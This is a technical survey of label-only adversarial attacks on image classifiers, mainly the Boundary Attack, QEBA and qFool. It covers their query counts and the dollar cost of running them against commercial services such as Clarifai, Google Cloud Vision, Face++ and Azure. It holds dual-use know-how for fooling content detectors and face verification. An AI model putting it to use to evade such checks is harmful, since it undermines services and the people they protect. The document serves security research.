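# The query cost of label-only attacks on image classifiers and commercial vision services

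## Attacks that see only a label, and what counts as a query

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Engineers build one by training a neural network on labelled photographs. Most of the research below uses ImageNet for testing, a collection with 1,000 categories. A very small, suitably chosen change to a photograph's pixel values can make such a network assign the wrong category, although the picture looks the same to a human eye. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2018) gives the example of a network that classifies a picture as a tiger cat and, after a small change, as a bus. Researchers call the altered picture an adversarial example. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first effective method for making them against neural networks to 2013.

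An attacker who has a copy of the network can directly compute how to change an image so that the network misclassifies it, but one who can only send images to a service and read the answers has to search by trial and error, and every trial is a query. Whether the attack threatens a working service depends largely on how many queries it needs and what each one costs.

### What a prediction service returns

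Inside the classifier there is more information than a category name. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, write the network as a function F that turns an image x into a list of probabilities, one per category, which sum to one. The label is the category with the largest of them:

C(x) = the category c for which F_c(x) is largest.

How much of this list the customer sees depends on the service. Google Cloud's guide to its Vision service shows a photograph of a street at night, for which the service returns Street 0.87, Snapshot 0.85, Town 0.85, Night 0.80 and Alley 0.71. These scores add up to about four, so they are not probabilities that sum to one, and by default the customer gets at most ten of them. For adult or violent content, the same service returns only one of five steps from "very unlikely" to "very likely", with no number, according to Google Cloud's *AnnotateImageResponse*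 reference page. Google Photos, an example used in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018), labels a user's pictures without giving scores, and a phone that unlocks by face recognition gives only a yes or a no.

Researchers classify attackers by what they can read. An attacker with the network's files can compute its gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each pixel value rises, and so knows which way to push each pixel. In a score-based attack, the attacker lacks the files but can estimate the gradient by comparing scores across many small changes to the picture. If a nudge lowers the score for "Street" from 0.872 to 0.869, it helped. In a decision-based attack, the attacker reads only the label. The label is "street" both before and after the nudge, so nearly every query far from the point where the label changes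 gives the attacker no information. Researchers also call these attacks label-only or hard-label, and *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) uses "soft-label" for the score-based kind.

Ilyas and colleagues attacked one ImageNet network using 2018 methods. The median attack took 11,550 queries with access to all the probabilities and 2.7 million with only the top label. Later label-only methods need far fewer queries.

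Label-only attacks also matter when a service returns scores. Brendel and colleagues tested theirs on the company Clarifai, whose service reported confidence scores, but withheld the scores from the attack. *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks on image classifiers, introduced a new attack for services that reveal scores for only the top few categories. The new attack beat earlier ones of its type but fell short of the best label-only attacks, because researchers had put much more work into the label-only case.

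Some attackers prepare on a substitute, a network of their own that resembles the target, and then use the result on the target. Computation on the substitute requires no queries, so an attack with a good substitute can have a much lower query count than one without.

*GuidedRay* (2026) states the usual rules of the game. The attacker starts from an image that the classifier labels correctly, and has a distance threshold ε and a query budget Q. Each query returns the top label and nothing else: no parameters, gradients, scores or training data. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label will do. In a targeted attack the label must be a particular wrong one, and the attacker holds at least one genuine picture of that category to start from. Formally, for an original x with label y, the attacker must find x′ such that

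C(x′) ≠ y (untargeted) or C(x′) = t (targeted), with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε, in at most Q queries.

Chen and colleagues found that the targeted version takes more queries to reach the same distance, most clearly on datasets with many classes. For a detector with only two answers, allowed and forbidden, the targeted and untargeted versions are the same.

When a service returns ten labels at once, a successful attack can be defined in more than one way. In the Clarifai test, Brendel and colleagues considered only the label with the highest score and counted the attack as successful when the service returned a different top label or none. A stricter test would require the true label to drop out of the whole list, which would presumably take more queries.

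### Measuring the change to an image

The perturbation is the difference between the altered image and the original, value by value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet networks, has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so it consists of d = 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers. Here each number runs from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). Two measures of size are in common use. For a perturbation with entries δ₁ to δ_d they are

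L2 distance = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

L-infinity distance = the largest of |δ₁|, |δ₂|, …, |δ_d|.

L2 and L-infinity distances can rank the same two changes in opposite order. If an attacker raises one of an image's 150,528 values from 0 to 1 and leaves the rest alone, both distances are 1, though hardly anyone would spot the altered pixel. If the attacker instead moves every value by 8/255, a threshold that many papers use for L-infinity, the L-infinity distance is only 0.03, but the L2 distance is 12.2. For images of this size, the L2 distance can be anywhere from 1 to 388 times the L-infinity distance (388 is the square root of 150,528). Converting a result from one measure to the other therefore requires the images themselves.

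The Boundary Attack paper uses a third quantity, the mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of values. This one does convert:

L2 distance = √(d × mean squared error) = 388 × √(mean squared error).

An error of 0.0001 is an L2 distance of about 3.9. If the change is spread evenly, each value moves by 0.01, or two to three of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Because the distance depends on the square root of the error, dividing the error by 100 divides the distance by only 10, so an error of 0.000001 is a distance of 0.39. For networks that take images of 299 by 299 pixels, the factor is 518 instead of 388.

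Brendel and colleagues describe their algorithm with pixel values from 0 to 255, but the errors they report fit only a scale from 0 to 1. One of their runs starts from an error of 0.14. On the 0 to 255 scale, random noise differs from any picture by a mean squared error of at least 5,400 on average, so a starting error of 0.14 would be impossible. A reader who assumed the wrong scale would misjudge every L2 distance by a factor of 255.

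### The Boundary Attack

Each image consists of 150,528 numbers, so it can be treated as a point in a space of 150,528 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is the surface where the label changes. For an untargeted attack, this is where the highest-scoring wrong label has the same score as the original label. The smallest successful perturbation moves the original image just past the nearest point on that surface.

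An attacker who sees only labels can still find a point on the decision boundary. The attacker takes the original image and any image the classifier labels differently, queries the image halfway between them, keeps the half of the line on which the label still changes, and repeats. Ten queries locate the crossing to within about a thousandth of the line's length. But that crossing may be very far from the boundary point nearest the original, and the attacker uses most of the queries to search for that point because a label doesn't show where it is.

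The Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues released in December 2017, uses a random walk to search for a wrongly labeled image close to the original. It starts from an image that already has a wrong label: random noise for an untargeted attack, or a real picture of the desired category for a targeted one. At each step the program moves the image sideways in a random direction, keeping its distance from the original the same, and then moves it slightly toward the original. If the label is still wrong, the new image replaces the old one. Otherwise the program discards the new image and tries again from the old one. As it runs, the program adjusts the sideways step so that about half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, and it shortens the inward step when too few inward moves do. Near the original the inward step shrinks toward zero, and the attack has then converged.

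NIST lists this as the first decision-based method. The paper claims only that the method was the first to work on deep networks and on images as complex as ImageNet's, since others had used labels alone to attack linear classifiers and small problems as early as 2004.

### Distance against queries

A query is one image sent to the classifier and one answer received. Images that the attack program rejects count as queries, as do those it tries while looking for a starting point. One step of the Boundary Attack can take two queries, because the program may test the image after the sideways move and again after the inward one. A single web request to Google's Vision interface can contain several queries, because the interface accepts a list of images.

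In work on networks the researcher has full access to, "query" can also mean a request that returns the gradient. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) reports an attack that comes close to its final distance in 10 to 20 queries of this kind. No commercial service supplies the gradient, so the figure has no bearing on label-only attacks.

An attack's progress is naturally shown as a curve, with the number of queries on the horizontal axis and the distance of the best image so far on the vertical axis. Brendel and colleagues drew one curve for each of 12 images. Later papers usually plot the median over a set of images, and *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) calls the result a query-distortion curve. The curve starts high, since the first wrongly labelled image may be pure noise, and falls for as long as the attack makes progress.

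The curve shows the distance reached with a given query budget, or the number of queries needed to reach a given distance. The number of queries an attack needs is defined only for a chosen distance, because the attack starts with a wrongly labelled image and spends all its queries bringing that image closer to the original. When Chen and colleagues ran the Boundary Attack on ImageNet, the median L2 distance was 32 after 5,000 queries and 2.7 after 20,000. For the same run, a paper could therefore correctly report 5,000 queries or fewer if the distance threshold were 35, or somewhere between 5,000 and 20,000 if it were 3.

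When the median curve reaches a threshold, half of the images have reached it, and the rest need more queries, sometimes many more. Papers therefore often also report a success rate, the share of images that the attack brings within a stated threshold on a stated query budget. *CGBA* (2023) reports both the median and the success rate, and adds the area under the median curve, which is smaller when the distance falls early. The area can be used to compare two attacks on the same images, but not to work out how many queries an attacker would have to pay for.

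### Money, time and sanctions

A query to a commercial service costs money. In 2018, Clarifai charged for its detector of sexual content at prices starting at $2.40 per thousand images after the first 2,500, and Ilyas and colleagues estimated that an attack of a million queries would cost $2,400.

Queries also take time, and a quota can limit how fast they are sent. Chen and colleagues cite a Google limit of 1,800 requests per minute in 2019. At that rate, a million queries take more than nine hours if each request carries one image. Even without a quota, the Boundary Attack would be slow because it needs each answer before it can choose the next image. If each answer took a fifth of a second to arrive, a million queries would take more than two days. Attacks that send queries in batches, such as Chen and colleagues' own, wait less for answers.

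A sanction by the service is the hardest cost to quantify. In *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) point out that each query flagged by a filter for forbidden content can bring the attacker closer to a suspended account or a blocked address. A query is flagged when the classifier puts it in the class the attacker wants to escape. Counting all queries equally leaves out this risk. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) therefore designs attacks to minimise total cost for any ratio between the cost of a high-cost query and that of a low-cost one.

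Not every attacker faces all of these constraints. Suya and colleagues describe a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware, with its parameters locked in an encrypted part of the processor. This attacker pays no fee per image, has no quota and has no account to lose. Time is the only remaining constraint. Several hundred thousand queries might be impractical on a service that monitors its customers, but here they may only require leaving the machine on overnight.

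## The Boundary Attack on ImageNet: distance against number of queries

Brendel and colleagues measured how close the Boundary Attack gets to the original image when run to convergence, and how many queries that takes. The two measurements come from different sets of images, and the paper gives intermediate distances for only a few runs. Those distances are enough to show that the first large reductions take a few thousand queries and the last small ones take hundreds of thousands.

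### The final distance

The final distance was measured on 250 ImageNet images and three widely used networks, VGG-19, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3. Three gradient-based attacks were run on the same networks for comparison. The Fast Gradient Sign Method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves the image along it until the label changes. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat, uses the gradient to locate the nearest point on it, moves the image there and repeats. The Carlini and Wagner attack runs a long numerical optimisation to find the smallest perturbation it can.

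The table shows the median over the images for untargeted attacks. The paper reports the mean squared error, shown in brackets. The L2 distance is the square root of this error multiplied by 388 for images of 224 by 224 pixels and by 518 for images of 299 by 299 pixels.

| Attack | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.39 (1.0 × 10⁻⁶) | 0.39 (1.0 × 10⁻⁶) | 0.51 (9.7 × 10⁻⁷) |
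| DeepFool | 0.17 (1.9 × 10⁻⁷) | 0.11 (7.5 × 10⁻⁸) | 0.12 (5.2 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Carlini and Wagner | 0.29 (5.7 × 10⁻⁷) | 0.18 (2.2 × 10⁻⁷) | 0.14 (7.6 × 10⁻⁸) |
| Boundary Attack | 0.21 (2.9 × 10⁻⁷) | 0.12 (1.0 × 10⁻⁷) | 0.13 (6.5 × 10⁻⁸) |

Using only labels, the Boundary Attack ended 12 to 24 percent farther from the original image than DeepFool, but closer than the Carlini and Wagner attack on all three networks. In *2.1 Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Bethge reports that its median perturbation was within a factor of two of the best attack's in every test, including those on smaller images.

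These changes are extremely small. A distance of 0.12 on ResNet-50, spread evenly over the image, changes each value by about 0.0003, less than a tenth of one brightness step in an ordinary image file. Such a file stores only whole steps, so saving the altered image could undo much of the attack.

Chance also affects where the attack ends. In ten runs on a single image, Brendel and colleagues found two end points. Five runs ended with errors of 4.4 to 4.8 × 10⁻⁸, and the other five with errors of 9.8 × 10⁻⁸ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁷, about 1.5 times as far from the original image in L2 distance. An attacker who reaches the farther end point and wants the nearer one has to run the whole attack again.

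The medians have no query counts and come from attacks that ran to convergence, so they don't show what distance an attacker could reach with a fixed number of queries.

### The number of queries

To compare how much computation the attacks need, Brendel and colleagues counted passes through ResNet-50, averaged over 20 images. A forward pass computes the network's prediction for one image, and a backward pass computes the gradient. DeepFool needed about 7 forward and 37 backward passes, and the Carlini and Wagner attack needed 16,000 of each. The Boundary Attack needed no backward passes but 1.2 million forward passes per image, each of which is a query.

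The paper gives no spread around this average, and 20 images is a small sample. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer (2020) also report about a million queries per image in *SurFree*, but they read that figure from the original paper's curves for 12 images, so it isn't an independent measurement. Papers that stop the attack at a larger distance report fewer queries.

A default setting can also end a run long before convergence. Foolbox, the software library that includes the attack's original implementation, stops after 25,000 steps unless the user raises the limit. Even at two queries per step, that is 50,000 queries, about 4 percent of the average on ResNet-50.

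Brendel and colleagues acknowledge that their attack takes more computation to run, but say it needs far fewer queries if the attacker only wants a change that people barely notice. Their evidence is the 12 curves and one untargeted example. They print the error at 14 points for that example, and the table below gives seven of them. The last column is the size of the change if it were spread evenly over all values, in brightness steps out of 255.

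| Queries | Mean squared error | L2 distance | Brightness steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 145 | 95 |
| 1,053 | 0.0080 | 35 | 23 |
| 1,828 | 0.00056 | 9.2 | 6.0 |
| 3,470 | 0.00017 | 5.1 | 3.3 |
| 8,272 | 0.000044 | 2.6 | 1.7 |
| 42,213 | 0.0000061 | 0.96 | 0.6 |
| 200,667 | 0.0000012 | 0.43 | 0.3 |

They do not name the network. The L2 column assumes images of 224 by 224 pixels. If the network was Inception-v3, every distance would be a third larger than listed.

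The example supports the reply. After 8,272 queries the average change is under two brightness steps, which few people would notice in a photograph. The remaining 192,000 queries, 96 percent of the total, reduce the distance by a factor of six, from a change that is hard to see to one that an ordinary image file can barely represent. But the authors set no threshold for what people notice and tested no viewers, so "far fewer" does not correspond to an exact number. For this image, between 3,000 and 10,000 queries seems a fair reading.

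In the paper's targeted example, the attack starts from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moves it closer to the original image, a tiger cat, while keeping the Dalmatian label. After about 10,000 queries, people clearly recognise a cat and see no trace of the dog. The attack was still improving the image at 416,094 queries, the last point shown. The paper gives no distances for this run, so it can't go into the table.

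### Why the walk is slow

The attack needs many queries to cover the last part of the distance, and a flat decision boundary is enough to explain most of this. The rough estimate below is this report's own, not a result from the Boundary Attack paper, although parts of it match published results.

The assumption of a flat boundary has some support. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) proves that if the boundary curves little enough, the distance from an image to the boundary in a random direction is about √d times the shortest distance, where d is the number of values in the image. The paper's experiments on deep networks agreed closely with the theory. For an ImageNet picture √d is 388, so if the nearest boundary point is at a distance of 0.2, random noise has to reach a distance of nearly 80 to change the label.

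The same factor of 388 slows the random walk. Let h be the shortest distance from the original to the boundary, and D the distance from the original to the current image, which sits on the boundary. Two lines run from the original, one to the current image and one straight to the nearest boundary point, along the boundary's normal (the direction perpendicular to it). Let f be the angle between them. Then

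cos(f) = h / D and tan²(f) = D²/h² − 1.

Far from the original, f is close to 90 degrees. At the nearest boundary point, f is zero and no further improvement is possible.

The program now proposes a new image by moving sideways in a random direction by a fraction s of the current distance, and then inward by a fraction e.

1. The sideways move helps only as far as it carries the image deeper into the region with the wrong label. The program doesn't know which direction does that. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any particular one, and the useful part of the move is only about z/√d of its length. Here z is a draw from the standard normal distribution, so it is negative half the time and lies between −1 and 1 about two thirds of the time.

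2. The program has to bend the sideways move slightly inward to keep the distance from the original unchanged. This brings the image back toward the region with the correct label by a fraction s²/2.

3. The inward move brings it back by a further fraction e.

The proposal survives, meaning that the label is still wrong, if the lucky part of the sideways move makes up for both losses:

e + s²/2 ≤ s · z · tan(f) / √d.

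Maho and colleagues derived an exact condition for this kind of move on a flat boundary, and it reduces to this one when the steps are small.

The condition limits both step sizes. The loss s²/2 grows with the square of the sideways step, and the lucky part grows only in proportion to it, so a long sideways step nearly always fails. A short one usually leaves room for only a very short inward step. The best compromise is a sideways step of about 1.2 · tan(f)/√d and an inward step of about 0.7 · tan²(f)/d. About 12 percent of proposals then survive. Multiplying the inward step by the survival rate gives the average gain:

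average reduction in distance per proposal ≈ 0.08 · tan²(f) / d, as a fraction of the current distance.

Suppose the image is ten times as far from the original as the nearest boundary point. Then tan²(f) is about 100, the best sideways step is 3 percent of the distance, and the best inward step is 0.05 percent. Seven out of eight proposals fail, so the average proposal shortens the distance by about 0.0055 percent.

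*Drift Theory in Continuous Search Spaces* (Akimoto, Auger and Glasmachers, 2018) analyses a simple random search that tries a random step and keeps it if it brings the search closer to the target. Its formula for the chance that a step succeeds with a given gain has the same form as the one that follows from the condition above. The paper proves that each step reduces the remaining distance by a fraction of order 1/d, so in this problem every halving of the distance takes about the same number of steps. The Boundary Attack has the additional factor tan²(f), which falls as the image approaches the original, so each halving takes more queries than the one before.

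### Four times the queries for half the distance

When D is much larger than h, tan²(f) is close to D²/h². A query therefore shortens the distance by a fraction of about 0.08 · D²/(h² · d), if each proposal takes one query. Shortening D by a small fraction raises 1/D² by twice that fraction, so each query adds

2 × 0.08 · D²/(h² · d) × 1/D² ≈ 0.17 / (h² · d)

to 1/D². The current distance has cancelled out, so every query adds the same amount. After the first few queries the starting value of 1/D² hardly matters, and

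D² ≈ 6 · h² · d / (number of queries).

The squared distance thus falls in proportion to one over the number of queries, and halving the distance takes about four times as many queries in total. This holds while the number of queries is well below d, about 150,000 here. Beyond that, D is no longer much larger than h, and progress is slower still. Without the approximation for large D, the best possible walk on a flat boundary would need these totals:

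| Distance as a multiple of the shortest distance | Queries |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 5 | 37,000 |
| 2.5 | 160,000 |
| 1.25 | 930,000 |

The last three points of the published example provide a test of the rule. Between 8,272 and 42,213 queries, the count rises by a factor of 5.1, so the distance should fall by a factor of √5.1, or 2.3. It fell by a factor of 2.7, which is only fair agreement. Between 42,213 and 200,667 queries, the count rises by a factor of 4.75, so the distance should fall by a factor of 2.2. It fell by just under 2.3, which is good agreement.

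The absolute numbers are plausible too. If the walk in the example had always used the best step sizes, its last point would imply that the nearest boundary point is at an L2 distance of about 0.19, which is within the range of the Boundary Attack's medians on the three networks, 0.12 to 0.21. By the same estimate, getting close to the nearest point takes around a million queries, the same order of magnitude as the measured average of 1.2 million. Some of this agreement may be luck, since the example is a single image, real boundaries curve, and the program sometimes uses two queries for one proposal.

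On any boundary of this kind, progress slows as the attack continues, because the gain per query depends on tan²(f). With a shortest distance of 0.19, the best average gain per query is about 0.13 percent at the example's 1,828-query point and 0.0002 percent at its last point.

Early in the example, the distance also falls faster than the four-for-two rule allows. Between 1,828 and 8,272 queries, the count rises by a factor of 4.5 and the squared distance falls by a factor of 13. One likely reason is that the boundary need not be flat far from the original image. In an untargeted attack, any of the 999 wrong labels counts as success, so the walk can cross into the region of another label whose boundary is closer to the original. For instance, the distance hardly changes between 454 and 711 queries but roughly halves between 1,053 and 1,229.

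The program's small initial steps may also make the curve steeper for a while, because the walk starts out behind the best possible one and then catches up. In Foolbox, both step sizes begin at 1 percent of the current distance. At that size, reducing the distance from 145 to 9.2 takes about 275 inward moves, even if every one succeeds. The published points are not enough to separate the two effects.

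### What better step sizes could save

The program does not use the best step sizes, and the estimate shows roughly how much this worsens its performance. Brendel and colleagues tune the sideways step so that about half of the sideways moves keep the wrong label, the share expected where the boundary looks flat at that step size. For the complete move, sideways and inward, they suggest a minimum success rate of, for example, 25 percent. The inward step shrinks if this rate is too low and grows if it is too high. In Foolbox, each adjustment multiplies or divides a step by 1.5, and the attack stops once the inward step is below one ten-millionth of the distance.

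On a flat boundary, the fastest walk would keep the wrong label in only about 28 percent of its sideways moves and 12 percent of its complete moves. If a quarter of complete moves must succeed instead, the best possible gain per proposal is about two thirds of the maximum. If 45 percent of sideways moves must also succeed, it drops to about 40 percent of the maximum. Perfect tuning could therefore reduce the number of queries by a factor of perhaps two or three, but a run to convergence would still take hundreds of thousands.

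The shortest distance h matters much more, because the number of queries needed to reach a fixed distance threshold grows with the square of h. The targeted attacks on VGG-19 ended at a median L2 distance of 1.22, compared with 0.21 for the untargeted ones, because the nearest image with one particular wrong label is usually farther away than the nearest image with any wrong label. If these medians are close to the true shortest distances, a targeted attack needs roughly 34 times as many queries as an untargeted one to reach the same distance. This applies only to thresholds well above 1.22, since about half of the targeted runs never got closer than that.

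*Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) notes the Boundary Attack's low query efficiency, which *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* attributes to a blind search. The search is blind in that each random direction is independent of the earlier ones. Every answer contains a little information about the direction of the boundary's normal, but the program uses the answers only to accept or reject an image and to adjust its two step sizes. Brendel and colleagues suggested improving this by choosing new directions based on which recent ones had succeeded or failed.

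## The first tests on commercial services: Clarifai, Google Cloud Vision and Face++

Researchers ran ResNet-50 themselves, so the Boundary Attack's 1.2 million queries per image took only computing time. A commercial service would have charged them for every query, which is why the label-only tests that researchers ran on live services between 2017 and 2021 were small. These tests show that such attacks can fool commercial classifiers, but most used one or two pictures per service, too few to tell how often an attack succeeds at a given price.

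### Clarifai's brand and celebrity models

Brendel and colleagues tried the Boundary Attack on two Clarifai models, one that recognises over 500 brands and another that recognises over 10,000 celebrities. They chose photographs with a clearly visible logo or face, cropped them to a square, shrank them to 100 by 100 pixels and checked that Clarifai identified each one correctly. They gave the attack only the names Clarifai returned, without the confidence scores.

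The paper shows five altered pictures for each model. Clarifai found no logo in four of the brand pictures and mistook the fifth for the Warner Brothers logo. It identified each of the five celebrities as someone else.

For a few pictures, including those with the Shell and SAP logos, the mean squared error was about 10⁻⁷, as small as on the ImageNet networks. In an ordinary image file, that is equivalent to changing about 200 of the 30,000 values by one brightness step. Most errors, however, were between 0.001 and 0.01. For images of this size, that range corresponds to L2 distances of 5.5 to 17, or 8 to 25 brightness steps per value if the change is spread evenly. The authors describe the noise as slightly noticeable in some pictures and conclude that Clarifai's models were harder to attack than ImageNet networks.

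That conclusion can't be supported without a query count, and the paper reports neither the number of queries nor the cost of these tests. In the paper's ImageNet example, the error fell from 0.01 to 0.001 between roughly 1,000 and 1,800 queries. The Clarifai runs may have ended with errors in this range because the models resisted the attack or because the researchers stopped early. An early stop is plausible given the price. At $2.40 per thousand images, which Clarifai charged for another of its models in 2018, ten runs of 1.2 million queries would have cost $28,800.

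### Three kinds of access and a price

The $2.40 figure comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who grouped attackers by what the service returns to them. In their query-limited setting, the attacker gets the probability of every category but can send only a limited number of queries. In the partial-information setting, the service returns scores only for the top few labels, and the scores need not be probabilities. In the label-only setting, it returns a ranked list of labels without scores, and a decision-based attack is the case where that list has one label.

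They tested all three settings with targeted attacks on Inception-v3 at an L-infinity threshold of 0.05, using 100 images in the label-only setting and 1,000 in each of the other two. The table's last column multiplies their median number of queries by Clarifai's price.

| Setting | What the attacker saw | Success rate | Median queries | Cost per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query-limited | all probabilities | 99.2% | 11,550 | $28 |
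| Partial-information | top label and its score | 93.6% | 49,624 | $119 |
| Label-only | top label | 90% | 2,700,000 | $6,480 |

The label-only attack needs so many queries because it has to estimate a score from labels alone. It sends 50 copies of the current image, each with slightly different random noise, and counts how often the desired label comes back. The count rises as the image moves deeper into the region with that label. The attack needs about 50 such counts to estimate one gradient, so a single step takes about 2,500 queries. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) reports a rerun of the original code in which the median was 2.48 million queries and no attack succeeded in fewer than 276,000.

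Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a million queries to Clarifai's detector of sexual content would cost $2,400, but they report no attack of that length on it. The detector has only two possible answers, so attacking it could take a very different number of queries than attacking an ImageNet network.

The paper's live demonstration attacked Google Cloud Vision using the scores it returned. The attack started from a photograph of a dog and changed it until it looked like a picture of skiers, while Google's top label remained "dog". The L-infinity threshold was 0.1, twice the one in the ImageNet tests. The paper shows one image and gives no query count. The demonstration shows that an attacker can succeed with a few scores of unknown meaning, but it did not test attacks that use only labels.

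### Google Cloud Vision with labels alone

In *Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation*, Guo, Frank and Weinberger (2018) ran the Boundary Attack on Google Cloud Vision without using its scores. An attack succeeded if the new top label was not among the labels for the original image and the mean squared error was at most 0.001. On the one image they show, a picture of a dog, the standard attack had not reached that error after 8,000 queries. A version limited to smooth changes across the image gave a fairly unobtrusive result after 1,000.

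On ResNet-50, the median successful run of the standard attack took 4,020 queries to reach the same error. Google's classifier may be harder to attack, or the picture may have needed unusually many queries, since the counts on ResNet-50 ranged up to the limit of 30,000. Hidden image processing could also have raised the count. In the same paper, the standard attack made no progress against a network that compressed every image as a JPEG before classifying it, and a customer can't see whether a service does something similar.

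*Guessing Smart* shows two attacks on Google Cloud Vision and defines its own rule for success in each. Both use a version of the Boundary Attack that chooses its random steps using prior knowledge about images. For a photograph of a person, the top label had to contain the word "bear", and words such as "face" and "person" could not appear in the list. The attack met this rule after 346 queries, with a perturbation that was still visible. For a street scene, no label could mention pedestrians or anything related to them, and the paper shows the result after 1,000 queries.

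These counts look low compared with the paper's own test on 1,000 ImageNet images, where the same attack brought 4 percent of images within the distance threshold in 500 queries, 10 percent in 1,000 and 85 percent in 15,000. The Google tasks were probably easier, because more images can satisfy a rule that accepts any kind of bear than one that requires a single ImageNet category. Without a distance for either picture, nobody can check whether they would have met the ImageNet threshold.

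Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2019), in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack*, do report distances. Their attack, qFool, finds a point on the decision boundary, queries many slightly different images around it and uses the labels to estimate which way the boundary faces. It then searches from the original image in that direction. On Google Cloud Vision they used only the top label and show two pictures:

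- Google's label for a picture of a dog changed from "dog like mammal" to "hair" after 1,500 queries, at an error of 7.5 × 10⁻⁵. This is about 2 brightness steps per value.
- The label for another picture changed from "flag" to "sky" after 500 queries, at an error of 2.7 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.4 brightness steps.

The flag result is better than the attack's typical performance on any network Liu and colleagues ran themselves. The best median error they report, on 50 images with about 10,000 queries, was 6.2 × 10⁻⁶, on VGG-19. This picture was probably an easy one, since it seems unlikely that Google's service was more than twenty times easier to attack than VGG-19. Google's scores don't sum to one, so several correct labels can have nearly equal scores, and "sky" may well be a correct label for a picture of a flag. In that case a tiny change could swap the top two labels while the classifier still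 detected the flag. Liu and colleagues instead interpret the result as the model failing to detect the flag at all. They give no success rate for the service.

### Face++ and Azure

Megvii's Face++ service compares two photographs and returns its confidence that they show the same person. Li, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *QEBA*, reduced this to a yes or no by treating anything above 50 percent as a match. They point out that people who log in to a phone by face usually learn only whether they passed. The attack changed a photograph of a man to make it more like one of a woman, while Face++ continued to match the result to the man. In a second test, on Microsoft Azure's face detector, the attack changed a photograph of a cat to make it more like one of the same woman, while Azure continued to find no face.

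QEBA builds on the HopSkipJump attack of 2019. Both estimate a direction from about 100 test images around a boundary point, but QEBA restricts the changes to those images to a smaller set of patterns. Its three versions use coarse patterns, low-frequency patterns and patterns computed from the gradients of other networks. The table shows the mean squared error at the last published point, with the L2 distance in brackets.

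| Attack | Face++ after 6,147 queries | Azure after 6,352 queries |
|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 0.0144 (47) | 0.0148 (47) |
| QEBA, coarse patterns | 0.0122 (43) | 0.0054 (29) |
| QEBA, low-frequency patterns | 0.0026 (20) | 0.0040 (25) |
| QEBA, gradient patterns | 0.0082 (35) | 0.0026 (20) |

HopSkipJump improved little on Face++ after its first 139 queries. Its error was 0.0152 at that point, and the next 6,000 queries reduced the distance by less than 3 percent. The final picture still shows two pairs of eyes. Even the best result on Face++ would change each pixel value by 13 brightness steps if the change were spread evenly.

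On a face-recognition network that Li and colleagues trained themselves, HopSkipJump reached an error of 0.001 within 5,000 queries for 90 percent of 50 image pairs. None of the four attacks reached that error on Face++. Part of the gap may come from the task, since their own network had to distinguish only 100 people. Rounding may also contribute, because a service receives image files with whole brightness steps. The test changes in their own experiments began at around 0.0002 of a step per value, and rounding would erase changes that small almost everywhere. On the live services, they dealt with this by calculating the direction from the rounded images.

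Low-frequency patterns worked best on Face++ and gradient patterns on Azure. Each service was tested with only one pair of pictures, so the difference could be due to the services, the pictures or chance. On 50 pairs of ImageNet images, the three versions performed almost equally well. They reached an error of 0.001 within 5,000 queries for 36 to 42 percent of pairs, compared with 16 percent for HopSkipJump.

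### Why the samples were so small

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Image Classifiers With Adaptive Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, Brunner (2022) tests commercial services on a single picture, citing cost. The thesis uses 200 images and up to 15,000 queries per image for networks run locally. The same test on a live service could take 3 million queries and cost several thousand dollars, at roughly $1 per thousand queries. Brunner instead used one street scene and limited the attack to 3,000 queries, or about $3, on each of three services in February 2021: Azure, Amazon Rekognition and Clarifai. Some services took up to a second to answer, and the limit kept every run under an hour. On all three, the attack removed every label that implied people were present. The noise was barely noticeable in the Azure picture but visible in the Amazon one.

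*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) tested 50 random images on Google Cloud Vision. Its score-based attack removed the top three labels from the results for about 70 percent of the images within 5,000 queries. The low-frequency Boundary Attack, which uses only labels, succeeded on 25 percent, with its perturbation capped at the largest from a successful run of the score-based attack. Google charged $1.50 per thousand queries, so each image cost at most $7.50. The paper left out other attacks because they might have cost up to $150 per image.

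In this test, the label-only attack cost at most $30 for each image on which it succeeded ($7.50 divided by the 25 percent success rate). Because the test used only 50 images, the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is wide, from about 15 to 38 percent, which puts the upper limit on the cost between $20 and $50.

With smaller samples the margin is far wider. Suppose that an attack succeeds on all n images in a random sample. The lowest true success rate that is still compatible with this result, at 95 percent confidence, is

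lowest success rate = 0.05^(1/n).

The formula gives 22 percent for two images, 55 percent for five and 74 percent for ten. These figures are also too high for most of these tests, because the formula assumes that the researchers picked the images at random and reported every attempt. Brendel and colleagues selected their images by hand, and a paper that shows two successes may have left out any number of failures.

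A success rate also needs a distance threshold, because the Boundary Attack and QEBA start from an image that already has the wrong label. Li and colleagues set no threshold for the live tests and compare the attacks by image quality instead, so a reader can't tell whether an L2 distance of 20 on Face++ counts as a success.

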